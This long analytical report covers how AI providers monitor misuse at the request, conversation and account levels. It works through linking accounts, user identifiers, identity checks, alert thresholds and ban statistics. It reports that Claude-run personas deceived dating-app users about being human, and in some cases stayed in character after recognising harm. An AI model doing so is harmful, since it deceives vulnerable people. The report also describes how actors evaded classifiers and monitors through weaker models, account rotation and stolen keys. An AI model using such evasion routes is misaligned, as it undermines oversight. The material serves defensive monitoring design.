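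GTG-15001 would have been hard to detect even by monitoring whole conversations. In this case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users believed everyone they met was human. About three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

The studio's standing instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible within any exchange. A sequential monitor rereading a conversation would have found only flirtation. An honest companion service, whose customers know they are talking to software, would produce much the same text.

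At the account level, a provider could have seen thousands of personas, but an honest companion service might have thousands too. The decisive fact, that the apps advertised their service as fully human, did not appear in the conversations. Other evidence was easier to get, since the studio also used Claude to build the apps, and developer documentation showed features that were active only during app store review. Connecting the programming work with the chats would have given a provider much better grounds for an alert than monitoring the chats alone.

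The exchanges themselves also contained faint signs. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character. One such remark among millions of messages might not justify an investigation, but an account monitor could collect such remarks and raise an alert after the tenth or the fiftieth.

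A third case in the same report involved GTG-27006, a procurement manager in Russia who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane, which made the activity particularly hard to identify. But the actor also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A query-level monitor might catch such a briefing, but only an account monitor could then go back to the requests for quotes and work out what they were for.

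### Delay, cost, stored data and false alarms

| | Request | Conversation | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest useful alert | Before the user receives the answer | At the message that completes the pattern | After days or weeks, if the activity is spread out |
| Computing | Reads each exchange once | Rereads the conversation as it grows | Scores or summarises each exchange, then rereads a short record |
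| Data the provider must keep | None after the check | The conversation, while it continues | A record of past activity |
| What it catches best | Requests that are harmful on their face | A harmful aim that emerges in one sitting | Research, personas and messages spread over many sittings |
| Whom it tends to flag wrongly | Novelists and security teachers | People whose long conversations take a sensitive turn | Recruiters, investigators and people who share an account |

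The delay at the account level comes mostly from waiting for enough requests to connect, and by the time the monitor has them, the user already has the answers. The monitor can run every time a request arrives, but in the invented case it would have found only a request for a career summary on the first Monday. The provider could raise a justified alert on the second Friday at the earliest, perhaps a little before the telephone call.

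The compute a monitor uses depends mostly on how often it rereads its record. Suppose an account makes 400 requests in a month, in 20 conversations of 20 requests each. A query-level classifier reads 400 exchanges. A sequential monitor, which rereads the conversation so far after every request, reads 4,200. An account monitor that rereads a 30-request buffer after every request reads about 11,600, in addition to scoring each new request. If it rereads the buffer only once a day, it reads at most 900. A monitor that reread the account's whole history after every request would read about 80,000.

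Reusing earlier computation saves less with a buffer than with a conversation, because new arrivals keep reordering the buffer. In Azarafrooz's test, an average of about 44% of the buffer, counting from the top, stayed the same between checks. For reconnaissance, a daily check is probably a sensible compromise. Research on a target may take weeks, so a few hours' delay matters less than it would for a request to make malware.

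Each level also makes different mistakes. A query-level classifier flags people for a single alarming sentence, such as a crime writer's question about poisons. A sequential monitor would usually clear the writer because the earlier messages are about plot and characters. But it may wrongly flag someone who starts by asking about a colleague's career and ends with a complaint about that colleague to the personnel department.

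An account monitor will tend to flag people who research others for a living, because their histories resemble an attacker's. It also treats everyone who uses an account as one person. In a small law firm with a single subscription, one employee might look up the finance director before a meeting, another might transcribe her talk for a client, and a third might ask how her company pays its bills. Together they would produce the same pattern as in the invented case. The same thing could happen with an API customer, whose account may combine requests from thousands of strangers.

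### What query-level monitoring does best

These weaknesses of account monitoring are one reason to value checks on single requests. The most important reason is that these checks can stop an answer before the user receives it, which a later ban can't do.

A query-level check also works on an account's first request. Many of the actors in Anthropic's report used newly created accounts, which have no history for an account monitor to examine. The check needs almost no stored data, so a provider can run it for customers with zero data retention. A sequential monitor can often work for these customers too, because many APIs require the customer's software to resend the whole conversation with each request. The monitor can then reread the conversation even if the provider kept no copy.

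One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how much a well-defined check can achieve without identifying the user. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages working with Claude on bird flu adapted to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave only limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design.

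They could do so because Anthropic could specify the forbidden subject in advance. Some reconnaissance requests are just as explicit. Claude refused open requests for profiling and propaganda from GTG-34007, the Iranian security units, although it didn't refuse many of their requests for surveillance software. If a user asks for a woman's address and says it is to frighten her, the provider doesn't need to wait for a pattern of behavior.

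Most preparation is less explicit. Anthropic found in its biology cases that a classifier can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm when the same request could serve either purpose. It concluded that providers also need information about accounts and institutions, and enough retained data to identify misuse. The argument applies even more strongly to research on people, because a provider could restrict advanced virology to approved laboratories but couldn't realistically require credentials from everyone who asks what a finance director does.

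### Matching the level to the preparation

| Preparation | Most suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a dossier in order to harass someone | Request | The user states the purpose |
| Cloning a voice from an uploaded recording | Request | The service can require proof of consent before it makes the clone |
| Trying to clone several strangers' voices | Account | One failed match may be an accident, but five are not likely to be |
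| Researching one person in a single sitting | Conversation | The questions come together and share a target |
| Researching one person over several weeks | Account, with records grouped by the person researched | Each conversation looks harmless |
| Having an agent profile 200 people | Conversation, including the agent's searches | One instruction can start thousands of actions |
| Building false personas | Account | The contradictions appear between conversations |
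| Deceiving people through an app built on the model | Account, with outside information | The conversations may look the same as an honest app's |

A provider can monitor at more than one level. In Azarafrooz's harder set, the best single method caught 19 of the 26 attacks, and at least one of the three methods caught 21. Banning an account whenever any method raised an alert would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. It makes more sense to give each level a different job. The query-level check runs on every query and blocks what is plainly harmful. Its refusals and uncertain scores go into the account's record, which a slower model reads only when it contains enough to justify a review.

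Such a system could still miss the user researching the finance director, because none of the four requests would produce a refusal or even a doubtful score. To find that user, the provider would have to record the name of the person each conversation was about and notice when the same name recurred. It couldn't keep those names for a customer with zero data retention, so all four requests would go through if each opened a new conversation.

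## Linking accounts run by the same actor

The user who researched the finance director sent all four requests from one account. If two had come from a work account and two from a private one, each account's record would have contained only half the pattern, even if it was complete. Account-level monitoring treats each account as a separate person, which is wrong when one actor uses several accounts or several people share one.

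A provider needs evidence that the same actor runs several accounts before it combines their records. Having two accounts is not suspicious in itself, since many people have a work account and a personal one.

### One actor behind many accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-54006, a person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news through 29 Claude accounts and rotated among them to avoid usage limits and detection. A custom program sent the requests, and across the accounts each batch consisted of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. A reviewer who found that format in two accounts would have good reason to suspect that one person ran both. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations but doesn't say what connected the 29 accounts.

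GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify which customer is sending a request. The hacktivist's requests therefore appeared in the records of the keys' owners, mixed with their normal traffic. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 organisations and built a database in which anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

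Requests made with a stolen key appear under the owner's account, so better information about the account holder doesn't help. The account's past activity is more useful. If an online shop's account was only used to answer questions about deliveries and is now used to research party donors, either a thief has the key or the shop has changed its business. The provider can ask the shop, which would want to stop a thief's requests because it is paying for them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells customers to revoke an exposed key promptly and replace it.

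### One account behind many people

Another of Anthropic's cases began with an account that was used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies (intermediary servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One of them, a virologist, had produced the whole application in about an hour. Monitoring by account would have combined the virologist's work with everyone else's in a single record, and a summary of that record would not have accurately described any one customer.

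Some people whose requests come through such accounts don't know they are using the provider's model. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent about 56 in ten days, no more than an ordinary user might send. A rule that flags high volume would easily catch the virologist's reseller but miss most of Moonshot's accounts. If one of Moonshot's customers had been researching a finance director, someone other than that customer would have committed the account fraud.

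A ban may achieve little if the provider can't recognise the operator afterwards. One example is a platform for life scientists that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform reached Claude through a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of the researchers' requests, but its developers also used Claude to build the platform, through resellers and fake accounts outside that service.

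In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with other AI labs and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic recognised the operator again, since it describes the developers' later activity. It doesn't explain how, but with new identities, the names on the subscriptions can't have helped much.

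### What can connect two accounts

A provider starts with the information people give when they register. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information. Providers can also compare how and when people use their accounts, and for what purpose.

| Evidence | What would suggest one actor | How strangers come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card | An employer or parent pays for several people |
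| Network | The same internet address | They share an office, a university or a VPN |
| Device | The same browser and hardware details | They use a library computer, or the same common laptop |
| Timing | One account starts as another stops | Coincidence, which is frequent on a large service |
| Files | The same unpublished list or recording | They are colleagues on one project |
| Templates | The same long instructions | They copied them from a public website |

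Registration details work best against people who aren't trying to hide. Someone who opens two accounts with their own credit card is much easier to link than someone who disguises the connection, but is also much less likely to be a threat. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, connected through home internet addresses, and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

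A single match between two accounts can be weak evidence that the same actor runs both. One example is a shared VPN exit, the server through which a VPN's customers reach the internet. Suppose 2,000 accounts use the same exit in a month, and one actor runs 10 of them. The 2,000 accounts form 1,999,000 pairs, and the actor runs both accounts in only 45 of them. A provider that linked every pair would be right about once in every 44,000 links. Anthropic noticed a shared commercial VPN exit in two of the three operations it grouped as GTG-14021, the Chinese police and state security cluster. The operations also resembled each other in purpose, vocabulary and targets, and without that resemblance the shared exit would have been very weak evidence of a link.

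Timing has the same weakness but can strengthen other evidence. The 70 invented news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The timing matters because the articles were nearly the same. Thousands of unrelated accounts on a large AI service will send something in any three-minute period.

Files and templates can be more revealing because an actor needs them for the work. If two accounts uploaded the same three recordings of the finance director, with the same background noise removed, they probably belong to one person or to people working together. In GTG-84006, the operation linked to an Iranian opposition group, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but Anthropic found the same playbook throughout. At least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media outlets, so the playbook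 connected an organisation's staff rather than one person's accounts.

Shared tools can also make unrelated actors look like the same one. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, and GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, both used publicly available software for automated attacks, although Anthropic found no connection between their cases. A monitor that treated the software's standard instructions as a signature would have attributed both cases to one actor.

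A provider can compare files or templates only if it has kept something from the earlier requests. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction individually. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

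### Missed links and false links

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two errors a provider can make. If the provider splits one actor's activity into separate histories, an attack may get through. If it merges the histories of unrelated people, their harmless requests may look harmful together, and the provider may block them.

In the invented case, a missed link leaves two accounts with two ordinary requests each, but a false link could make unrelated requests look like the full pattern. For example, 40 small firms in an office building might share one internet connection. A recruiter at one firm summarises a finance director's career, a conference organiser at another transcribes her talks, and a supplier at a third asks how her company approves payments. If the provider treats the shared IP address as proof of a single actor,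 it will mistake these three people for one fraudster.

False links can also join into larger false groups. The supplier may share a home computer with her husband, whose employer pays for his account with a card that also pays for 200 colleagues' accounts. If the provider joins every account that matches any other, the group will include everyone in the building, the couple and the husband's colleagues. A more careful provider would record how strong each link is and require either one strong match or several independent weak ones. It would also not group two accounts merely because each matches a third.

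Correctly linking accounts to one actor does not establish what each account is used for. Anthropic connected nine accounts to GTG-27005, a team of Russian freelancers who were building software for armed drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary, harmless freelance work. Judging the nine together by their average request might have missed the weapons work, because the ordinary work would have diluted it. A link is most useful for deciding which accounts to review next, and a reviewer still has to read what each account did. Anthropic says that in its weapons development cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, which would include those eight.

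Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it linked by mistake in any of the September cases, or how many members of a network it later discovered it had missed.

### Grouping similar requests across accounts

A provider can also look for related activity without working out who owns which account. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is in the context of its conversation. Software then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares it with the centre of each cluster of earlier activity. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one.

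Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. When several moderately suspicious entries have accumulated, or when a new request is alarming enough by itself, a language model reviews the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow it. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

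The researchers spread each simulated cyberattack across accounts and hid it in harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor with a similar false positive rate caught 75%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and wrongful refusals in 1.5% of the harmless conversations, the clustering monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%.

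Those gains are worthwhile, but wrongly interrupting 1.5% of harmless conversations still means about 400 interruptions in every 27,200. Real services have a much larger share of harmless traffic than either test, and the researchers report that the advantage narrows as that share becomes very large. Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor and exposed new forms of both linking errors. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They were surprised to find that the monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same prompt when they switch accounts.

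The method would need changes to find reconnaissance, because it collects suspicious fragments, and the requests about the finance director are not suspicious. A provider could instead group accounts by the person they research. Four accounts asking about the finance director within two weeks would stand out because she is obscure, but millions asking about a film star would not. If her company is hiring, though, the four accounts may belong to four candidates preparing for interviews. Similar requests show only a common interest, so the provider needs payment, device or other evidence to tell whether one person runs the accounts.

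Sun and colleagues proved in August 2026 that a monitor cannot combine strong protection against spread-out attacks in general with a low rate of wrongful blocks if it sees only requests and cannot link the identities behind them. They name reliable identity linkage as one way past this limit. When people use a model through another company's product, that linkage usually depends on that company.

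### Identifiers for an API customer's users

Suppose the user researched the finance director through a sales app built on a provider's model. The provider would see the four requests under the app's account, mixed in with those of thousands of salespeople. If the app sends an end-user identifier with each request, the provider can see which requests came from the same person without being given that person's name.

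The app attaches a string of characters to every request. OpenAI recommends making the string by hashing the user's name or email address, which always turns the same input into the same scrambled output, so all four requests would carry the same string. For people who haven't logged in, the app can send a session identifier instead, but a visitor who returns the next day may then look new. OpenAI doesn't require these identifiers. Anthropic has a similar optional field for a hash or other opaque string, and says it may use the value to help detect abuse.

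Many apps reach models through another intermediary, which has to pass the identifier on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its service forwards one value to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the field each company expects. If a model is unavailable, the service sends the same value with the request to another model. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the company instead combines the app's value with other values into its own hashed identity. A person who used two apps would probably appear under two unrelated strings, so identifiers help a provider follow someone within one product more than across several.

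Sending user identifiers can help customers keep their own access. OpenAI says that if it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, a customer that doesn't send identifiers may temporarily lose access for its entire organisation. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. OpenRouter likewise warns that requests without an identifier share one identity, so a block caused by one person can affect everybody on the account.

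A mistake then harms one user, possibly for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company can block an identifier completely after a high-confidence violation and currently has no way to unblock it. If two colleagues share a login to the sales app, they share an identifier, and one may lose access because of the other. The person who broke the rules may open a new account with the app and receive a new identifier, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent that.

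The system relies on customers to report honestly which user sent each request. An ordinary sales app gains nothing by lying about this, but a reseller that hides its customers has no reason to identify them. *Safety checks* mentions only biological and chemical activity as current grounds for blocking an identifier, so even an accurate identifier may do little about reconnaissance unless OpenAI extends those grounds.

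### Identity checks and verified access

Identity checks try to tie an account to a real person or registered business. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can require a check when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

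Such checks make large pools of accounts harder to build. An actor who wants 29 verified accounts needs 29 sets of documents or 29 willing people, unless the same document can verify more than one account. Anthropic doesn't say on its page whether it would notice the same passport on two accounts. It says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, which might or might not permit comparing documents across accounts.

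A genuine document also doesn't prove that its owner controls the account. GTG-50020 got past identity checks on financial and marketplace sites, partly by tricking people into verifying themselves and then taking over their sessions. Stolen API keys create the same problem, because the victim may have passed every check before the thief took the key.

Verified-access programmes go further by tying a particular use to a particular organisation. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, Daybreak, requires participants to use the organisation, workspace and project named in their approval, and forbids them to extend that access to customers or other outsiders. An earlier version, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, also ruled out resale and didn't grant zero data retention by default. OpenAI has a programme for the life sciences as well. Under terms like Daybreak's, an account corresponds much more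 closely to one known group of people, and if a stranger's work appears in it, somebody has broken the agreement.

These programmes offer a less restricted model in return for scrutiny. Recruiters and salespeople don't need a less restricted model to research a finance director, so few would apply. A provider could still offer verification to newsrooms, banks' fraud teams and investigators whose work resembles profiling, to avoid flagging them by mistake. It should not treat verification as permanent clearance, since a licensed investigator can also stalk someone.

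### Who loses when accounts need a name

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity requirements reduce access and privacy. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, consumer privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about what will happen to their stored data. Anthropic replies that its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't copy them, and that neither company uses them for marketing. Anthropic can still consult the records when necessary and will share them where the law requires.

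That exception may not trouble most people, but an exiled dissident has to consider which governments might obtain a valid order and what would happen to relatives if the records leaked. A pseudonymous account gives the dissident some protection even if the provider later makes a mistake.

If a woman has left a violent partner who kept her passport, she may have only a temporary paper document until a new one arrives, and Anthropic doesn't accept those. It also rejects expired and digital documents, which will exclude some refugees and homeless people. If the woman and her former partner once shared a laptop or a payment card, the provider may also link her account to his and ban her for what he did.

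A man looking for a woman's address can pass the identity check with his own driving licence. He needs only one account to search for her, so a one-account limit doesn't stop him, and the provider can't learn from his real name why he wants the address. Verification might deter him if he expects the police to trace him. Otherwise, a universal check would exclude her without stopping him.

The case for identity checks is much stronger against resellers and actors with hundreds of accounts, because they need more identities than they have people. A provider can require documents only for accounts that show signs of bulk registration or resale, and for unusually dangerous capabilities, and let people do ordinary research without giving a legal name. Where it asks for documents, it could accept a confirmation from a women's shelter or a refugee organisation instead. That would take staff time,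 and some actors would forge the letters, but it would give access to people who can't verify themselves with a passport.

Selective checks still affect some legitimate users. Anthropic treats use from Iran as a reason to verify an account. The Iranian propaganda institutions in its report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around the country block, and a dissident in Tehran would have to do the same. Anthropic might then ask both for documents, and the institution could probably produce a convincing foreign passport more easily than the dissident could.

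## Setting the alert threshold and measuring the results

After a provider works out which accounts belong together, it must decide how suspicious an account has to look before anyone acts. That threshold depends heavily on how rare attackers are. The earlier example had 10 attackers among 10,000 accounts, and attackers may be far rarer on a large service.

### Why a good monitor produces mostly false alarms

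Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 1,000 of them are preparing attacks. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 950 of the attackers and about 1 million innocent accounts. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all of them would take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 90 people.

The provider can run a second check on the flagged accounts only. If that check has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, it leaves 760 attackers and about 1,000 innocent accounts, which one person could review in about two months.

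| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 950 | About 1 million | 0.095% |
| After the second check | 760 | About 1,000 | 43% |

The price of this improvement is 190 more missed attackers, for a total of 240.

The figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes, so that an innocent account flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be flagged by the second. Independence is hard to achieve when detecting reconnaissance. The first check flags recruiters because they research people, and a second model reading the same conversations would probably flag them for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent accounts, about 50,000 would remain and precision would be 1.5%. A check that uses different evidence, such as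 whether the recruiting agency exists, is more likely to be independent.

The base rate matters just as much, and the provider doesn't know it in advance. The same two checks would have a precision of 7% if there were 100 attackers on the service instead of 1,000, and 88% if there were 10,000.

The provider also has to measure the false positive rate for whatever it intends to act on, such as a session or an account. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds using whole sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. The same applies to accounts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of conversations, and its errors are independent, an innocent user with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Alfano and colleagues also note that a threshold set on one dataset can give a different false positive rate on another, so a provider would need to keep checking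 the rate as its users change.

### Combining weak signals

It is easier to combine evidence using odds than percentages. In the example, the odds that a random account belongs to an attacker are about 1 to 100,000. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among attackers than among innocent users. The provider multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

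posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

The first check in the example has a ratio of 95% ÷ 1% = 95, and the second has 80% ÷ 0.1% = 800. Multiplying 1/100,000 by both ratios gives odds of 0.76 to 1, or a probability of 43%, as in the table.

No single request in the finance director's case is nearly that informative. But suppose an account shows five independent signals, each ten times as common among attackers as among other users. Each signal multiplies the odds of an attack by ten, so the first raises them only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, but all five together make an attack as likely as not.

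A missing signal also lowers the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. If half of attackers and 5% of innocent users show a signal, then 50% of attackers and 95% of innocent users lack it, so its absence multiplies the odds by about 0.53. An account with four of the five signals would have odds of about 1 to 19, or a 5% chance of belonging to an attacker.

Multiplying the ratios overstates the odds when two signals reflect the same fact. Suppose a monitor counts requests for colleagues' job titles as one signal and questions about who reports to whom as another, each with a ratio of 10. If nearly everyone who asks for job titles also asks about reporting lines, whether recruiter or fraudster, the second signal adds almost no information. Its correct ratio is its frequency among attackers who have shown the first signal, divided by its frequency among innocent users who have shown the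 first signal. Here that ratio is about 1, so the odds should rise about tenfold, not a hundredfold.

Such mistakes grow quickly. If only two of the five signals were independent and the other three repeated them, the true odds would be 1 to 1,000, and a provider that multiplied all five would treat a 0.1% chance as a 50% chance. Signals of reconnaissance often share a cause. A headhunter uses templates, extracts data in bulk and handles many profiles, and a person living in a country the provider blocks needs a VPN and a foreign phone number. Measuring how often each combination occurs takes a lot of data, so a provider may do better to group signals that share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

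### How much suspicion justifies acting

Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that an account is preparing an attack. If the provider acts, there is a 1 − p chance that the user is innocent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of acting against an innocent user. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing an attacker. Acting is cheaper when

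p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold differs between actions because C_false differs. Suppose a missed attack costs $50,000. Reviewing an innocent account costs $100, including an amount for the intrusion on the user's privacy. Banning an innocent user costs $20,000, because people may lose work or a business may lose the product it runs on the model. The threshold for review is then 100/50,100, or 0.2%, and the threshold for a ban is 20,000/70,000, or 29%.

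In the example with 100 million accounts, 0.095% of the accounts left after the first check belong to attackers, which is too few to justify review. After the second check, the share rises to 43%, which would apparently justify an immediate ban, although the ban would remove about 1,000 innocent users to stop 760 attackers.

The formula allows this because it compares a ban only with doing nothing. The provider could also review the accounts first. If a $100 review always gave the right answer, an immediate ban would be cheaper only when p was above 99.5%, where (1 − p) × 20,000 is less than 100. Reviewers make mistakes, especially about reconnaissance. If they cleared one attacker in ten and wrongly banned one innocent user in 20, the threshold for banning without review would fall to about 79%, still far above 29%.

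C_miss should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) uses "uplift" for how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it. A banned actor may carry on without the model, so a ban might prevent little more than the uplift. If the prevented harm were a fifth of the $50,000, the threshold for banning rather than doing nothing would rise from 29% to 67%.

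These figures are invented, and nobody can convincingly put a number on the harm of a stalker finding a woman's new address. Still, the formula makes disagreements easier to see. Someone who wants reviewers to open an account only when the chance of an attack exceeds 1% treats a missed attack as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Someone who cares more about privacy might accept that ratio, while a fraud victim might find it outrageous.

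OpenAI already separates these decisions when it looks for users who may commit violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a flag can be dismissed or can lead to more detailed human review or a ban. The number of reviewers may determine the first threshold before anyone estimates the harm from errors. Pramod and colleagues argue that review capacity determines how many false positives a provider can handle, and they set their thresholds using only scores on harmless transcripts.

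### Anthropic's score for ranking actors

Reviewers also need to know which accounts to open first. In their study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues score each actor's risk with the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It sums three components, one each for the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the harm, and the total puts the actor in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

A traditional risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a zero in one component doesn't cancel out the other two. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit. Multiplication would put the risk at zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the model has produced something dangerous. In their other example,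 an actor with obvious intent has built malware but has no known victim. With hypothetical component scores of 8, 8 and 0, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 16.

That second case is the useful one for early detection, because an actor at the preparatory stage usually has no victim yet. But adding the components doesn't help if all three look low. The user who studied the finance director had no known history, got only clerical help from the model and had caused no visible harm, so this kind of score would probably rank the account near the bottom.

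Multiplying likelihood ratios doesn't have the same problem with missing evidence. The absent signal in the earlier calculation had a ratio of 0.53, so it roughly halved the odds instead of reducing them to zero. Likelihood ratios are used to estimate how likely an account is to be preparing an attack, whereas ARiES measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 60 is therefore not a 60% probability, and a provider can't compare it with the thresholds above. The score is closer to an estimate of C_miss, and a provider could use it to rank accounts that are equally likely to be hostile.

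Changes in the score over time are ambiguous too. The share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers have moved towards riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### What bans and appeals show about errors

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the numbers of account bans, appeals and reversals for the first half of 2026. The rows below for earlier periods come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

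| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

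Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, became more willing to admit them, or corrected a single large error.

The ban figures also don't show how many innocent people lost their accounts. Only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal, so the 42,000 reversals are a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. If the unappealed bans were mistaken at the same rate as the appealed ones were reversed, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. But some innocent users will have given up, and reviewers will have rejected some valid appeals.

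The figures are even less informative about reconnaissance. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists reasons for a ban that include repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. The total therefore counts a person who signed up from the wrong country the same as a fraudster. It also leaves out accounts that staff read and cleared, whose owners lost some privacy without knowing it.

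OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. In the "possible rate of error" section of its European Union report for 2024, OpenAI explains that trained staff usually review violations that can lead to an account's termination, but it gives no error rate for those decisions.

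The 2025 figures are in separate data files and cover only the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can produce several actions. The number of suspensions is therefore not the number of people locked out.

An incident in June 2026 shows how counting reversals can understate mistakes. OpenAI wrongly suspended some users and restored their access the same day, according to *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of the company's status notice. But in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was still rejecting appeals without explanation. A reply acknowledged that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and told users who were still locked out to contact support.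 In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, another user quoted a support message saying that staff couldn't reopen a final decision, even if they had reviewed the appeal before a broader fix was in place. If a user in that position was innocent, the statistics would still count the appeal as correctly rejected.

### Estimating how many attackers a monitor misses

Innocent users who are wrongly flagged can appeal, but attackers whom the monitor misses have good reason to keep quiet. Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts would hardly help, because after the first check in the example, only 50 attackers remain among about 99 million of them. A reviewer would have to read about 2 million accounts to find one attacker.

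A provider can test how early a new monitor raises an alert by replaying the histories of accounts it has already banned. It runs the monitor over each account's activity in the original order, without showing it anything that happened later, and records when the first alert appears. The test needs complete account histories, including those of innocent recruiters and reporters, because a monitor that flagged everyone on the first day would also catch every banned account immediately.

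Replay shares the bias of the published cases, since every banned account belongs to someone the provider caught. A monitor could end up detecting the careless actors that earlier monitors found while still missing careful ones. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping some cases out of the monitor's design, particularly those that began with an outside tip.

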